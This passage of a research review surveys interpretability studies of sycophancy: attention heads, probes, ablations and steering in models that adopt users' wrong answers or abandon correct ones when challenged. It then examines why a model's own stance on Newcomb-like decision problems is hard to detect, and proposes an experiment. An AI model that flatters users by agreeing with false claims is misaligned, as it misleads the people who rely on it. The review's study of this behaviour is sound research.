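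Pandey then set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's rate of agreement with users' wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge.

But if the heads carry the model's signal that a statement is wrong, silencing them should also make the model worse at judging statements. Its accuracy stayed stable, which suggests that it can judge them without those heads. Silencing the heads may also have made the model more likely to say "yes". The direction shared by the two tasks in Gemma promotes words such as "none" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other. The true-or-false test would not reveal a bias towards "yes", because the model answers it with different words. A neutral question such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"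 would be a better control.

The results for Qwen3-8B are more helpful because they are good evidence that a model can register an error and agree anyway. This model agreed with every wrong claim in Pandey's test set, and its accuracy on true-or-false questions was 50%, no better than guessing. Yet a probe trained to separate users' wrong claims from their right ones also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. The model presumably agreed with right claims too, so the probe can't have succeeded just by predicting whether the model would agree. The probe's success doesn't show that the model uses this information, and silencing the shared heads lowered Qwen3-8B's sycophancy by 61 percentage points, whereas it raised Gemma-2-2B's.

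Training can reduce sycophancy without removing the shared heads. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with 39% of wrong claims, and Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer fine-tuning, agreed with 3.5%. The number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. When Pandey deleted the direction that separates wrong claims from right ones, sycophancy rose by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. The newer model therefore seems to depend more on this direction when it disagrees with a user.

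### How the user's claim changes the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced the user's claim inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model multiple-choice science questions that it answered correctly until a user proposed a wrong answer. In their example, the correct answer is (D), helium, but the user says "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen.

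They patched activations at the end of the prompt from the run without an opinion into the run with one, and measured

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion).

Here Δ is the model's preference for the right answer over the user's, and a recovery of 1 means the patch fully restored that preference. As a control, they also patched into a run with no user opinion, in which they swapped the labels so that (B) referred to helium. The model should answer (B) in that run too, but only because the correct answer has a new label.

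In the control, patching had almost no effect before layer 17, which suggests that the model retrieves its answer from that layer onwards. With an opinion in the prompt, patching began to have an effect around layer 12. The user's claim therefore reaches the end of the prompt before the model retrieves its answer.

A small set of attention heads in early layers carries the user's claim. Probes on these heads could decode the user's answer but were poor at decoding the correct one. Silencing a few of the heads removed most of the sycophancy and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. Mostly the same heads mattered when the model answered in its own words, so they carry more than the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

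Silencing Pandey's heads made Gemma-2-2B agree with users more, while silencing these other heads made Llama-3.1-8B agree less. We would expect this if some heads carry the user's claim and others carry evidence against it. But the two results come from different models, and silencing Pandey's heads had the reverse effect in Qwen3-8B, so those heads do not always reduce agreement.

A model may never form the correct answer when the user has stated a wrong one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into scores for the possible answers, as if that layer were the last. Llama-3.1-8B developed a preference for the correct answer in its later layers when the user gave no opinion, but it never developed a strong one when the user gave a wrong opinion. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the attention heads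 that normally retrieve the correct answer retrieved the user's answer instead.

Pandey interprets similar measurements differently. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the difference between runs in which the model gave in to the user and runs in which it held firm was largest some layers before the end and smaller in the last layer. Pandey takes this as a sign that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it. However, if the model had first computed the correct answer in the runs where it gave in, those runs should have looked most like the others at that stage.

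The logit lens can also miss information that is not yet in the form of an answer. The model may therefore keep the knowledge it needs to answer correctly without forming a correct answer that it then hides. When researchers silence the heads that carry the user's claim, the model usually answers correctly again, so it can still use that knowledge.

The location of the mechanism is also in dispute. Noël reports in *Belief Without Justification* that in ten of eleven models, with up to 14 billion parameters, sycophancy depends on a single weight matrix outside the attention heads. Weakening the matrix's main direction reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 points. Several parts of a model could each be necessary for the same behaviour, so this finding doesn't invalidate the results for attention heads.

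### When the user only expresses doubt

A user can also challenge an answer without proposing another. Genadi and colleagues studied this in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. In one conversation, the model correctly answers that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*. The user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model responds with an apology and changes its answer.

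Linear probes on Gemma's residual stream separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic conversations with up to 99.6% accuracy. But the example conversations include the model's second reply, so a probe could score highly by detecting an apology. Steering gives better evidence. When Genadi and colleagues steered a small set of attention heads against the sycophantic direction, the sycophancy rate fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. These heads also attended unusually strongly to the user's expressions of doubt.

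The directions that Genadi and colleagues found overlapped little with directions that earlier researchers had found for truthfulness. Genadi and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on related but distinct mechanisms. Their study and Pandey's measure different things, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Pandey's direction separates users who are wrong from users who are right, while Genadi's directions separate replies in which the model gives in from replies in which it doesn't. A model could represent the user's error in one direction and its own concession in another.

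Chen and colleagues found that "Are you sure?" involves different attention heads than a stated opinion does. These heads suppress the model's original answer, which makes sense because the user hasn't given an alternative to copy.

Truth probes have given weak results on sycophantic replies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's answer to a neutral question, then built conversations in which the assistant agrees with a user who proposes either that answer or a different one. The assistant agrees in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. According to Pandey, truth probes separated the two cases with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.62.

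Pandey's explanation is that ordinary probes learn details specific to one task, while a direction computed from average differences keeps what the tasks share. But Pandey attributes the same transfer score, 0.83 on Gemma-2-2B, to average differences in one place and to an ordinary probe in another. The results could also differ because Pandey's probes read the user's claim before the model replies, whereas Ying and colleagues' examples include the reply. A model might represent the claim as false when it reads it, but no longer do so after repeating it.

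### Agreeing about facts and agreeing about opinions

Pandey also tested contested opinions such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." In five models, some of the same heads ranked highly for opinions, users' factual claims and true-or-false statements. But for opinions, the heads' outputs to the residual stream were nearly perpendicular to the factual direction, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. Between the two factual tasks, the average cosine similarity across the top heads ranged from 0.43 to 0.81.

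We should expect the factual and opinion directions to differ somewhat, because the factual direction separates wrong claims from right ones, and an opinion about pizza is neither right nor wrong. The opinion direction separates agreement with a contested claim from disagreement. Silencing the heads that all three tasks shared had small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions. It reduced agreement by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B but moved Gemma-2-2B slightly towards agreement. The evidence that models use these heads when they agree with opinions is therefore weak.

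In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving way to a user on facts with giving way on opinions. In the factual conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim, the user pushes back, and the model either concedes or holds firm. In the opinion conversations, the assistant starts from a neutral position and may then endorse the user's opinion. The researchers trained probes to detect sycophancy in one kind of conversation and tested them on both. The table gives the AUROC.

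| Model | Trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy were similar in Gemma, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, but not in Llama, where it was −0.11. Steering confirmed the difference. In Gemma, either vector worked well on both kinds of sycophancy. In Llama, each kind responded more to its own vector, which changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 59. The vector for the other kind changed them by 11 and 19 points.

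Baez and colleagues read the activations at the end of the conversation, after the model had conceded or held firm. Gemma-3-12B may concede in similar words on both kinds of question, so the shared direction could represent a way of replying rather than a judgment about the user's belief. This would also explain how Gemma can have one direction for conceding even though Pandey found that the heads of other models process factual errors and opinions differently.

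### "I believe" and "they believe"

If a model represents the user's beliefs separately from everyone else's, the same claim might affect it differently depending on who makes it. Wang and colleagues tested this with seven models with about seven billion parameters each. When a user proposed a wrong answer, the models adopted it 63.7% of the time on average. This rate changed little whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor.

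The researchers then rewrote the claim in the third person, so that "I am a professor of computer science, and I believe" became a statement about what a professor believes. All seven models followed the claim more often when it was in the first person, by 13.6% on average.

Until about layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first-person and third-person versions shifted the logit-lens predictions about equally far from those without an opinion. After that, the first-person version shifted them more. Near the end of the network, the average activations for the first-person and third-person professor prompts were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.04.

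That angle is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues measured activations relative to the average of the prompts they compared, so a different set of prompts could give a different angle. The two versions also contain different words, so the activations may distinguish "I" from "they" without storing two people's beliefs separately. The patching experiment doesn't settle this either, because it swapped activations between runs with and without a user's opinion, not between first-person and third-person prompts. It also swapped them at the last of Llama's 32 layers, where the answer has already formed.

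Newer models also respond to claims from people other than the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave wrong answers to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied the source of those answers. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' findings. But they followed a credible source, such as an expert or several sources that agreed, far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

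Shapira and colleagues also told the models in some cases that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The change in audience made little difference, so the models don't seem to agree with users mainly to please them. They may instead treat a user's claim as evidence and rely on it too much. When the researchers removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy from open models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. If the same weights handle both behaviors, they are not a dedicated store for the user's beliefs.

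### When the model has to report the user's belief

In sycophancy, a model gives the user's belief as its answer instead of its own. A model can also make the opposite error and answer from its own belief when asked about the user's. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested models with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge, belief and fact. In one task, a user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is "yes" even if X is false, but models often say "no" because they disagree with X.

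Suzgun and colleagues report that models were 80.7% accurate on tasks about a third person's beliefs, but only 54.4% accurate on tasks about beliefs the user stated in the first person. The version published in 2025, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and finds the same weakness in all of them. When the user's belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

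These scores might mean that models have trouble representing the user's belief, or that they misread the question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, argue that they misread it. They tested ten open-weight models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. When the models checked in their written reasoning whether the claim was true, they answered 25.1% of the questions about false beliefs correctly, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four expressions such as "I believe" and "I think".

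However, the right answer in this task is always "yes", so the instruction could have helped partly by making the models more agreeable. Nguyen and Salim tested for this bias when they reduced the models' attention to the claim. In Llama-3.1-8B, reducing attention raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. Attention to the claim seems to interfere with reporting the user's belief, at least in that model. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

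### How separate is the user's belief?

The representations of the fact and of the user's claim are the most clearly separated. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong claim, but its activations still distinguished wrong claims from right ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention heads that carry the user's claim contain little information about the correct answer. This separation can break down when the model produces its reply, which is when it would be most useful for lie detection.

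The evidence that models represent the user's beliefs separately from third parties' beliefs is mostly behavioural. Models treat "I believe" and "they believe" differently, but no experiment has changed a model's representation of the user's belief without changing its representation of a third party's belief. Such an experiment could give the model conflicting claims from the user and a third party, patch the activations for one claim, and then ask the model what each person believes.

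For both facts and opinions, what researchers find when a user disagrees depends on the model and on whether they examine the claim or the model's act of giving way. With opinions, they also have no neutral way to test what the model held beforehand. In Baez and colleagues' conversations, the assistant begins without stating a position, so its later agreement could replace an opinion it already had or be the first one it forms.

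## Why is a decision-theoretic stance harder to locate than a factual belief?

When a user insists on a wrong answer to a science question, a researcher can look inside the model for the right one, but a contested question has no agreed answer to look for. Decision theory illustrates this difference well because its disputes are unusually precise. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, but they mostly agree about what each theory recommends. A model's *decision-theoretic stance* would be a disposition to favour one of these theories, shown in its verdicts on problems where the theories recommend different choices.

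### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known of these problems, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed what you will do, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to one-box.

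| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. It compares actions by E[U | D = d], the expected utility U given that your decision D is d. If you one-box, the predictor probably foresaw it and filled the box. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility, the expected values are

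one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000,

two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected value even with a much less accurate predictor, as long as it is right more than 50.05% of the time.

*Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. It ranks actions by E[U | do(D = d)], where "do" means we imagine setting the decision from outside, so that it carries no information about the prediction. Your choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box. If q is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is. This is a *dominance* argument, because the lower row of the table pays more in each column.

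Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Arif Ahmed has defended it more recently. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and David Lewis (1981) developed the causal theory. One-boxers question whether two-boxing is rational, since evidential agents almost always leave with the million and causal agents almost never do. Causal theorists reply that the predictor gave the two groups different opportunities. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have left with nothing by taking it alone. The two sides disagree about whether to judge an action by how people who take it tend to fare or by what it changes in the situation they are already in.

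Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% of respondents accepted or leaned towards one box. Among philosophers of language, 25% favoured one box, 47% favoured two, and more than a quarter chose neither, according to the breakdown by specialty in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Some researchers reject both causal and evidential decision theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) holds that neither accurately captures the problem's causal structure, and Sjölander (2026) proposes a new theory in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*.

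### One verdict can fit several theories

Even if a model always one-boxed, that would not show that it favours evidential decision theory, because *functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, also recommends one-boxing. Under this theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of every copy of your decision procedure, including any copy or model of it that the predictor consulted.

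Two other problems help separate the theories. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put in the million only if it expected you to one-box after seeing it. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, you and another player who runs exactly the same program each cooperate or defect. You get more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but you both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

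| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Transparent version | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The evidential theory recommends a different choice in the transparent version because you already know what the boxes contain, so your choice gives you no evidence about them. A researcher therefore needs a model's verdicts on several problems to identify its stance. Ordinary behaviour is little help because all three theories recommend the same choice in most everyday decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella.

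### Reciting, applying, recommending and choosing

A model can also give the verdict of a theory without favouring it. Four activities are easy to mix up:

| Activity | Example of a request | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting | What is causal decision theory? | The model knows the content of the theory |
| Applying | What would a causal decision theorist do here? | It can work out the theory's verdict |
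| Recommending | What should I do here? | It endorses a verdict, at least in this conversation |
| Choosing | Here are the boxes. Take one or both. | It acts on a verdict |

A model can apply a decision theory correctly without endorsing it, so only its recommendations and choices bear on its stance. In an example from a comment on the online post *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, a model correctly said that a follower of causal decision theory would take both boxes, and explained why. But when asked what it would do or what the user should do, it fairly consistently recommended one box.

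A model can also recommend one option and choose another. According to *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), earlier tests found that leading models are fairly coherent, but that their actions can still diverge from their stated beliefs and implied preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' economic preferences change with how the options are presented, and argues that a model that can reason does not necessarily choose coherently. A model might therefore recommend one-boxing in an essay but take both boxes in a game, or change its answer when the boxes are replaced with envelopes. It would then be unclear which answer counts as its stance.

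### What models say about Newcomb-like problems

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Its *capability questions* test what models can do and have one uncontroversial answer, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Its *attitude questions* test what models favour, and decision theorists would disagree about the answers. More capable models tended to give answers more favourable to evidential decision theory. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic reported the same trend in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

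The cause of the trend is unclear. Better reasoning might lead models to evidential conclusions, but newer models may also have learned from more text by people who favour one-boxing.

Answers to some attitude questions depend on more than attitude. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*, Emery Cooper, who helped to build the dataset, listed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer, and set aside another 16 as "confounded". In one of the confounded questions, an AI assistant notices that a program Alice has written will make an agent behave more as causal than as evidential decision theory prescribes. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The dataset counts this as the causal answer, but a convinced evidential theorist could also think that Alice doesn't need a warning. On 13 of the 17 remaining questions,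 evidential and functional decision theory give the same answer, so most of these questions can't be used to tell those two stances apart.

### What models choose in a game

Kundu and colleagues tested choices instead of opinions by having nine models play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. The prompt included a percentage for how similar the other player's decision-making was to the model's own. Each model made every decision ten times.

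Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the stated similarity rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its games at 80% similarity, then fell back to zero at higher levels.

The models' written reasoning makes it less convincing to call the six models evidential and GPT-5.4 mini causal on the grounds that a causal theorist should defect however similar the other player is. In one game at 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 argued causally that defecting was the dominant action for both players, and defected. In another at the same level, it argued evidentially, calculating that cooperating had an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and cooperated.

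The figure of 1.4 depends on what the other player does when the two of them don't match. If s is the similarity, and a player who doesn't match does the opposite, the expected payoffs are

cooperate: 2s + 0(1 − s) = 2s,

defect: 1s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s.

Cooperating is then better only if s is above 0.75. More often, the models assumed that a player who doesn't match defects. Defecting then yields a payoff of 1 in every case, and cooperating is better once s passes 0.5. At a similarity of 60%, an evidential reasoner should defect under the first assumption but cooperate under the second. A model that defects at that level may still hold an evidential stance but make a different guess about the other player.

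Some of the cooperation had no good basis in any of the theories. In one condition, the models learned that the similarity score came from coin tosses or die rolls, which do not help predict the other player's choice. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt described how "different" the players were, with the percentages reversed to match, Gemma 4 31B cooperated only at a difference of 0%. A stable evidential stance should not depend on such wording. The results show that similarity affects what many models do, but are weak evidence that any of these models follows one theory.

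### No agreed label

Even if a model gave the same verdict however researchers asked, the stance behind that verdict would still be harder to find in its activations than a factual belief.

Truth probes need statements labelled true or false, and nobody can label "You should take only the opaque box" without taking a side. Anyone can label "Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box" as true, including causal theorists, because it only describes what a theory recommends. A probe trained on such sentences would measure what the model knows about decision theory.

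A researcher could instead train a probe on settled facts and apply it to the disputed sentence. A probability of 0.9 could mean that the model favours one-boxing, that it is about to say "one box", or that the sentence resembles claims people usually make with confidence. The researcher can check the probe against the right answers on settled facts, as Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion requires, but has no right answer to check it against for the disputed sentence.

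The criteria of coherence and use still apply. If the probe detects a stance, its output should be consistent across Newcomb's problem and its variants, and altering the activations it reads should change what the model chooses. But a model can apply causal decision theory coherently because a user told it to, so these tests can't show whose stance it is.

### One stance gives only one class of example

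A factual probe learns to distinguish statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false, and a single model supplies thousands of examples of each. But a model with a stable stance on Newcomb's problem supplies only one class of example. If it favours one-boxing, it does so in every prompt, so the probe has no examples of the same model favouring two-boxing. Rewriting the problem with new characters and sums of money only adds examples of the same class.

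Researchers can fill in the answers themselves, but this creates a different contrast. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested steering on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions, one of them on the tendency to one-box. Braun built a vector for each behaviour by contrastive activation addition, the method that Bortoletto and colleagues used, from 250 questions, each filled in once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the other answer. Other versions used instructions or worked examples to encourage either answer. In every version the researcher decides which examples count as one-boxing, so the method would work equally well on a model that always two-boxes or has no view.

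A simplified calculation shows what happens to the stance. Suppose the activation at the filled-in answer is a sum of three parts,

a = q + y·u + m·v,

where q encodes the question and u is the direction for the answer on the page. The number y is +1 if that answer is "one box" and −1 if it is "two boxes". The direction v encodes the model's own stance, and m is +1 if the model favours one-boxing and −1 if it favours two-boxing. Subtracting the "two boxes" activation from the "one box" activation gives

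(q + u + m·v) − (q − u + m·v) = 2u.

The stance cancels out because it is the same in both runs. A linear probe has the same problem, because a part of the activation that never varies only shifts the constant b, so putting weight on it doesn't improve the fit to the data.

The model might instead represent whether the answer on the page matches its stance. That would add a term m·y·r, where r is the direction for a match, and the difference would become 2(u + m·r). The difference would now depend on the stance. But m has the same value in every example, so we couldn't tell how much of the difference comes from the answer and how much from the match.

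Braun's results give another reason not to treat such a vector as the model's stance. Different kinds of training prompt produced vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in different directions but steered the model about equally well.

A model that chooses inconsistently supplies examples of both classes, but it has no settled stance for a probe to find. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, cooperated in seven games out of ten at 80% similarity. A probe fitted to the difference between those seven games and the other three would detect which line of argument the model had taken in each game.

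Pooling many contested questions is more promising. A model might favour one-boxing but reject some other disputed claim, so the data would include both agreement and disagreement. However, the labels would have to come from the model's own answers, so the probe could learn to predict the model's answer rather than detect its stance, as may have happened with the political claims in Kozlowski and colleagues' study. Separating the two requires an experiment designed to include cases where they differ.

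### Stances come with authors' names

Writers usually state settled facts, such as the capital of France, without saying who believes them. Writing about Newcomb's problem mostly reports who holds which position: Lewis takes both boxes, Ahmed takes one, and causal theorists have a reply. Even a forum post that begins "I would one-box" expresses the view of whoever wrote it. Training a model to predict such text therefore encourages it to connect each position with the people who defend it, much more than to adopt a position itself.

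This makes attribution a stronger rival explanation than it is for facts. If a model favours one-boxing, then "I favour this answer" and "Ahmed would accept this answer" may have the same label on every question in the data. Levinstein and Herrmann raise this objection to truth probes, but it is harder to answer for decision-theoretic stances. With facts, a researcher can sometimes rule out a particular person by finding something that person got wrong, but no one can look up whether a philosopher's position on Newcomb's problem is wrong.

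A model might also take both boxes because it defers to experts and has learned that philosophers in many fields lean that way, just as a person might repeat a doctor's opinion without having formed their own. Its answer would be consistent and would influence its choices, but it would rest on a belief about what other people think.

### How the question affects the stance

Asking the model directly for its own view seems an obvious way round this. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, found that the wording of the request has a large effect on whether a model takes a position at all. They put 104 questions to eight models from five companies, with five wordings of each question. Two language models then labelled every sentence of the replies. Liu and Ren measured

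stance density = (sentences that take a position) / (sentences that take a position + sentences that report facts or others' views).

A reply with two sentences of the first kind and six of the second has a density of 0.25.

| Wording of the request | Effect on position-taking |
|---|---|
| What is your take? | Moderate: a density of 0.27 to 0.48 in most models |
| What does mainstream expert opinion hold? | Close to zero |
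| Map out the range of existing opinions | Close to zero |
| As an agent with your own views, what is your position? | High |
| I think the answer is clear-cut. Do you agree? | Nearly as high, and higher in some models |

Asking for the model's own position instead of expert opinion raised the density in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.09 in Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.55 in Gemma 3 27B. Asking for the range of existing opinions suppressed positions as much as asking what experts think. Liu and Ren infer that the model stops taking positions when the request no longer treats it as the speaker responsible for the view, whether or not the request mentions experts.

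Phrases such as "I think" don't reliably show whether a language model has taken a stance. When asked for their "take", most models used almost no first-person phrases, yet a good share of their sentences expressed a stance. A researcher who collected activations only at the words "I think" would miss most of those sentences.

The direction of the position was not very stable either. Liu and Ren compared the models' overall positions across the three wordings that allow an overall position, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models scored between 0.22 and 0.49. Part of the disagreement may come from models that were neutral under one wording and took a side under another, but never switched sides.

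These results call for some caution because Liu and Ren sampled each reply only once and did not check the labels against human judgments. Their questions covered policy, social issues, personal values, facts, disputed empirical claims and taste, but not decision theory. If the pattern also holds there, prompting a model for "the main views on Newcomb's problem" will produce activations that represent many stances attributed to others and few or none of the model's own.

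Inviting the model to have a view creates the opposite problem. The phrase "as an agent with your own views" also describes a character, and a model's representation of contested claims can change with the character it plays. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal poll of five older models, asked the models how they would answer the survey's questions "if you had opinions on them". One reply to Newcomb's problem was "One box", with the advice to trust the predictor's accuracy. That could be the model's own stance, or its guess about what a version of itself with opinions would say.

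## What experiment would separate a model's own stance from an author's?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a language model represents its own stance on a decision problem separately from the stances of authors, users or characters. Researchers have probed a model for the difference between evidential and causal answers, and have steered models towards and away from one-boxing. But none of these studies varied the stance and its holder independently.

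### The closest existing studies

The closest existing experiment is a self-published project, *Activation Space Viewer*, which displays activations from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B for 350 pairs of answers to decision problems. One answer in each pair follows evidential decision theory and the other follows causal decision theory. According to a companion document, *Activation Projection Explainer*, the project ran each prompt twice, once with each ready-made answer filled in as the model's reply, so the model never chose between them. The project recorded the activations at each answer's last token and trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

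The probes performed well above chance even at layer 0, where the activation carries no information about the surrounding text. The explainer attributes this to wording, since evidential and causal answers often end in different tokens. The distance between the average evidential activation and the average causal one grew from 0.4 to about 145 by the last layer, but was only 9.1 after the network's final rescaling step. Activation vectors tend to get longer with depth, which tends to increase the distance between any two groups, so the growth may not show an increasingly robust distinction, as the explainer concludes.

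Even a robust distinction would show only that the model can distinguish evidential answers from causal ones, which it must do just to summarise the debate. The results also need an independent check, because an AI coding tool wrote the project's code and commentary. The project's main page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists further attempts to move the boundary between the two kinds of answer by steering and fine-tuning, but moving it would not show whether the model's own stance had changed or only its representation of an author's.

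*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared four ways of building a steering vector for a small Llama chat model, with one-boxing as one of many behaviours steered. With contrastive activation addition, the best of the four, the model chose one box on 64% of test questions when steered towards one-boxing and on 24% when steered away. But on questions where the unsteered model already preferred one box, steering towards one-boxing lowered the probability of that answer by an average of 6.6 percentage points. A direction that simply encoded how strongly the model favours one-boxing should not lower that probability.

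Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 behaviours, including one-boxing. For several of these behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. They also tested whether the vectors still worked after an instruction such as "You would 'one-box' when faced with Newcomb's Paradox." This instruction assigns the model a stance, but they did not test whether the model represents an assigned stance differently from one it already had.

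### A proposed design

Nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed here. Each prompt contains a problem like Newcomb's and several parties who could hold a stance on it. The design varies each party's stance independently, just as Noor's story separates what she believes from what is true.

| Holder | How the researcher sets the stance |
|---|---|
| A named author | A short passage in which the author defends one-boxing or two-boxing |
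| The user | A message that says "I would take one box" or "I would take both" |
| An assigned persona | Examples of the character's choices in earlier games |
| The model | Questions on which its stance already varies, or copies with different training |

Each prompt sets an author's view, the user's view, the view of a persona the model plays, and the answer the model has to write next, such as the first line of a debate speech for an assigned side. Each of these can take two values, so every problem has 2⁴ = 16 versions. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an author called Calder defends taking only one box, the user would take both, and the model plays a retired engineer who has always taken both. Another version changes only Calder's view. Running all 16 versions on two copies of the model with opposite stances gives 32 conditions per problem.

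The researcher should check that the persona's examples change its choices. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* gave models a long document that recommends cooperating with distant civilisations for reasons close to evidential decision theory. Gemini 3 Pro's answers to a set of Newcomb-like questions moved 29 percentage points towards the evidential side, and Claude Opus 4.5's moved 12. Two open models, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2, changed mainly on one question about whether they recognise the evidential concept, so they may have picked up the document's vocabulary without adopting its reasoning.

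### Two ways to get examples of both stances

A prompt can set the stance of an author or any other agent, but not the model's own, so every example has the same label for the model's own stance. Comparing models from different companies doesn't provide a second label, because *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* found that seven leading models from early 2026 all one-box in Newcomb's problem.

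The first solution is to train a linear probe to detect endorsement, using claims from other disputes. A researcher could collect a thousand contested claims from ethics, politics and metaphysics, ask the model about each in ten wordings, and keep the claims on which its answer hardly ever changes. The researcher would then train the probe on the model's activations to separate the claims it accepts from those it rejects. These activations would be recorded while the model reads each claim for an unrelated purpose, such as counting the commas, so that it isn't about to give a verdict.

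The researcher would then apply this *endorsement probe* to "You should take only the opaque box" and "You should take both boxes". The probe's training data included no decision theory, so it can't have learned which answer to score higher. A much higher score for the first sentence would be some evidence that the model endorses one-boxing.

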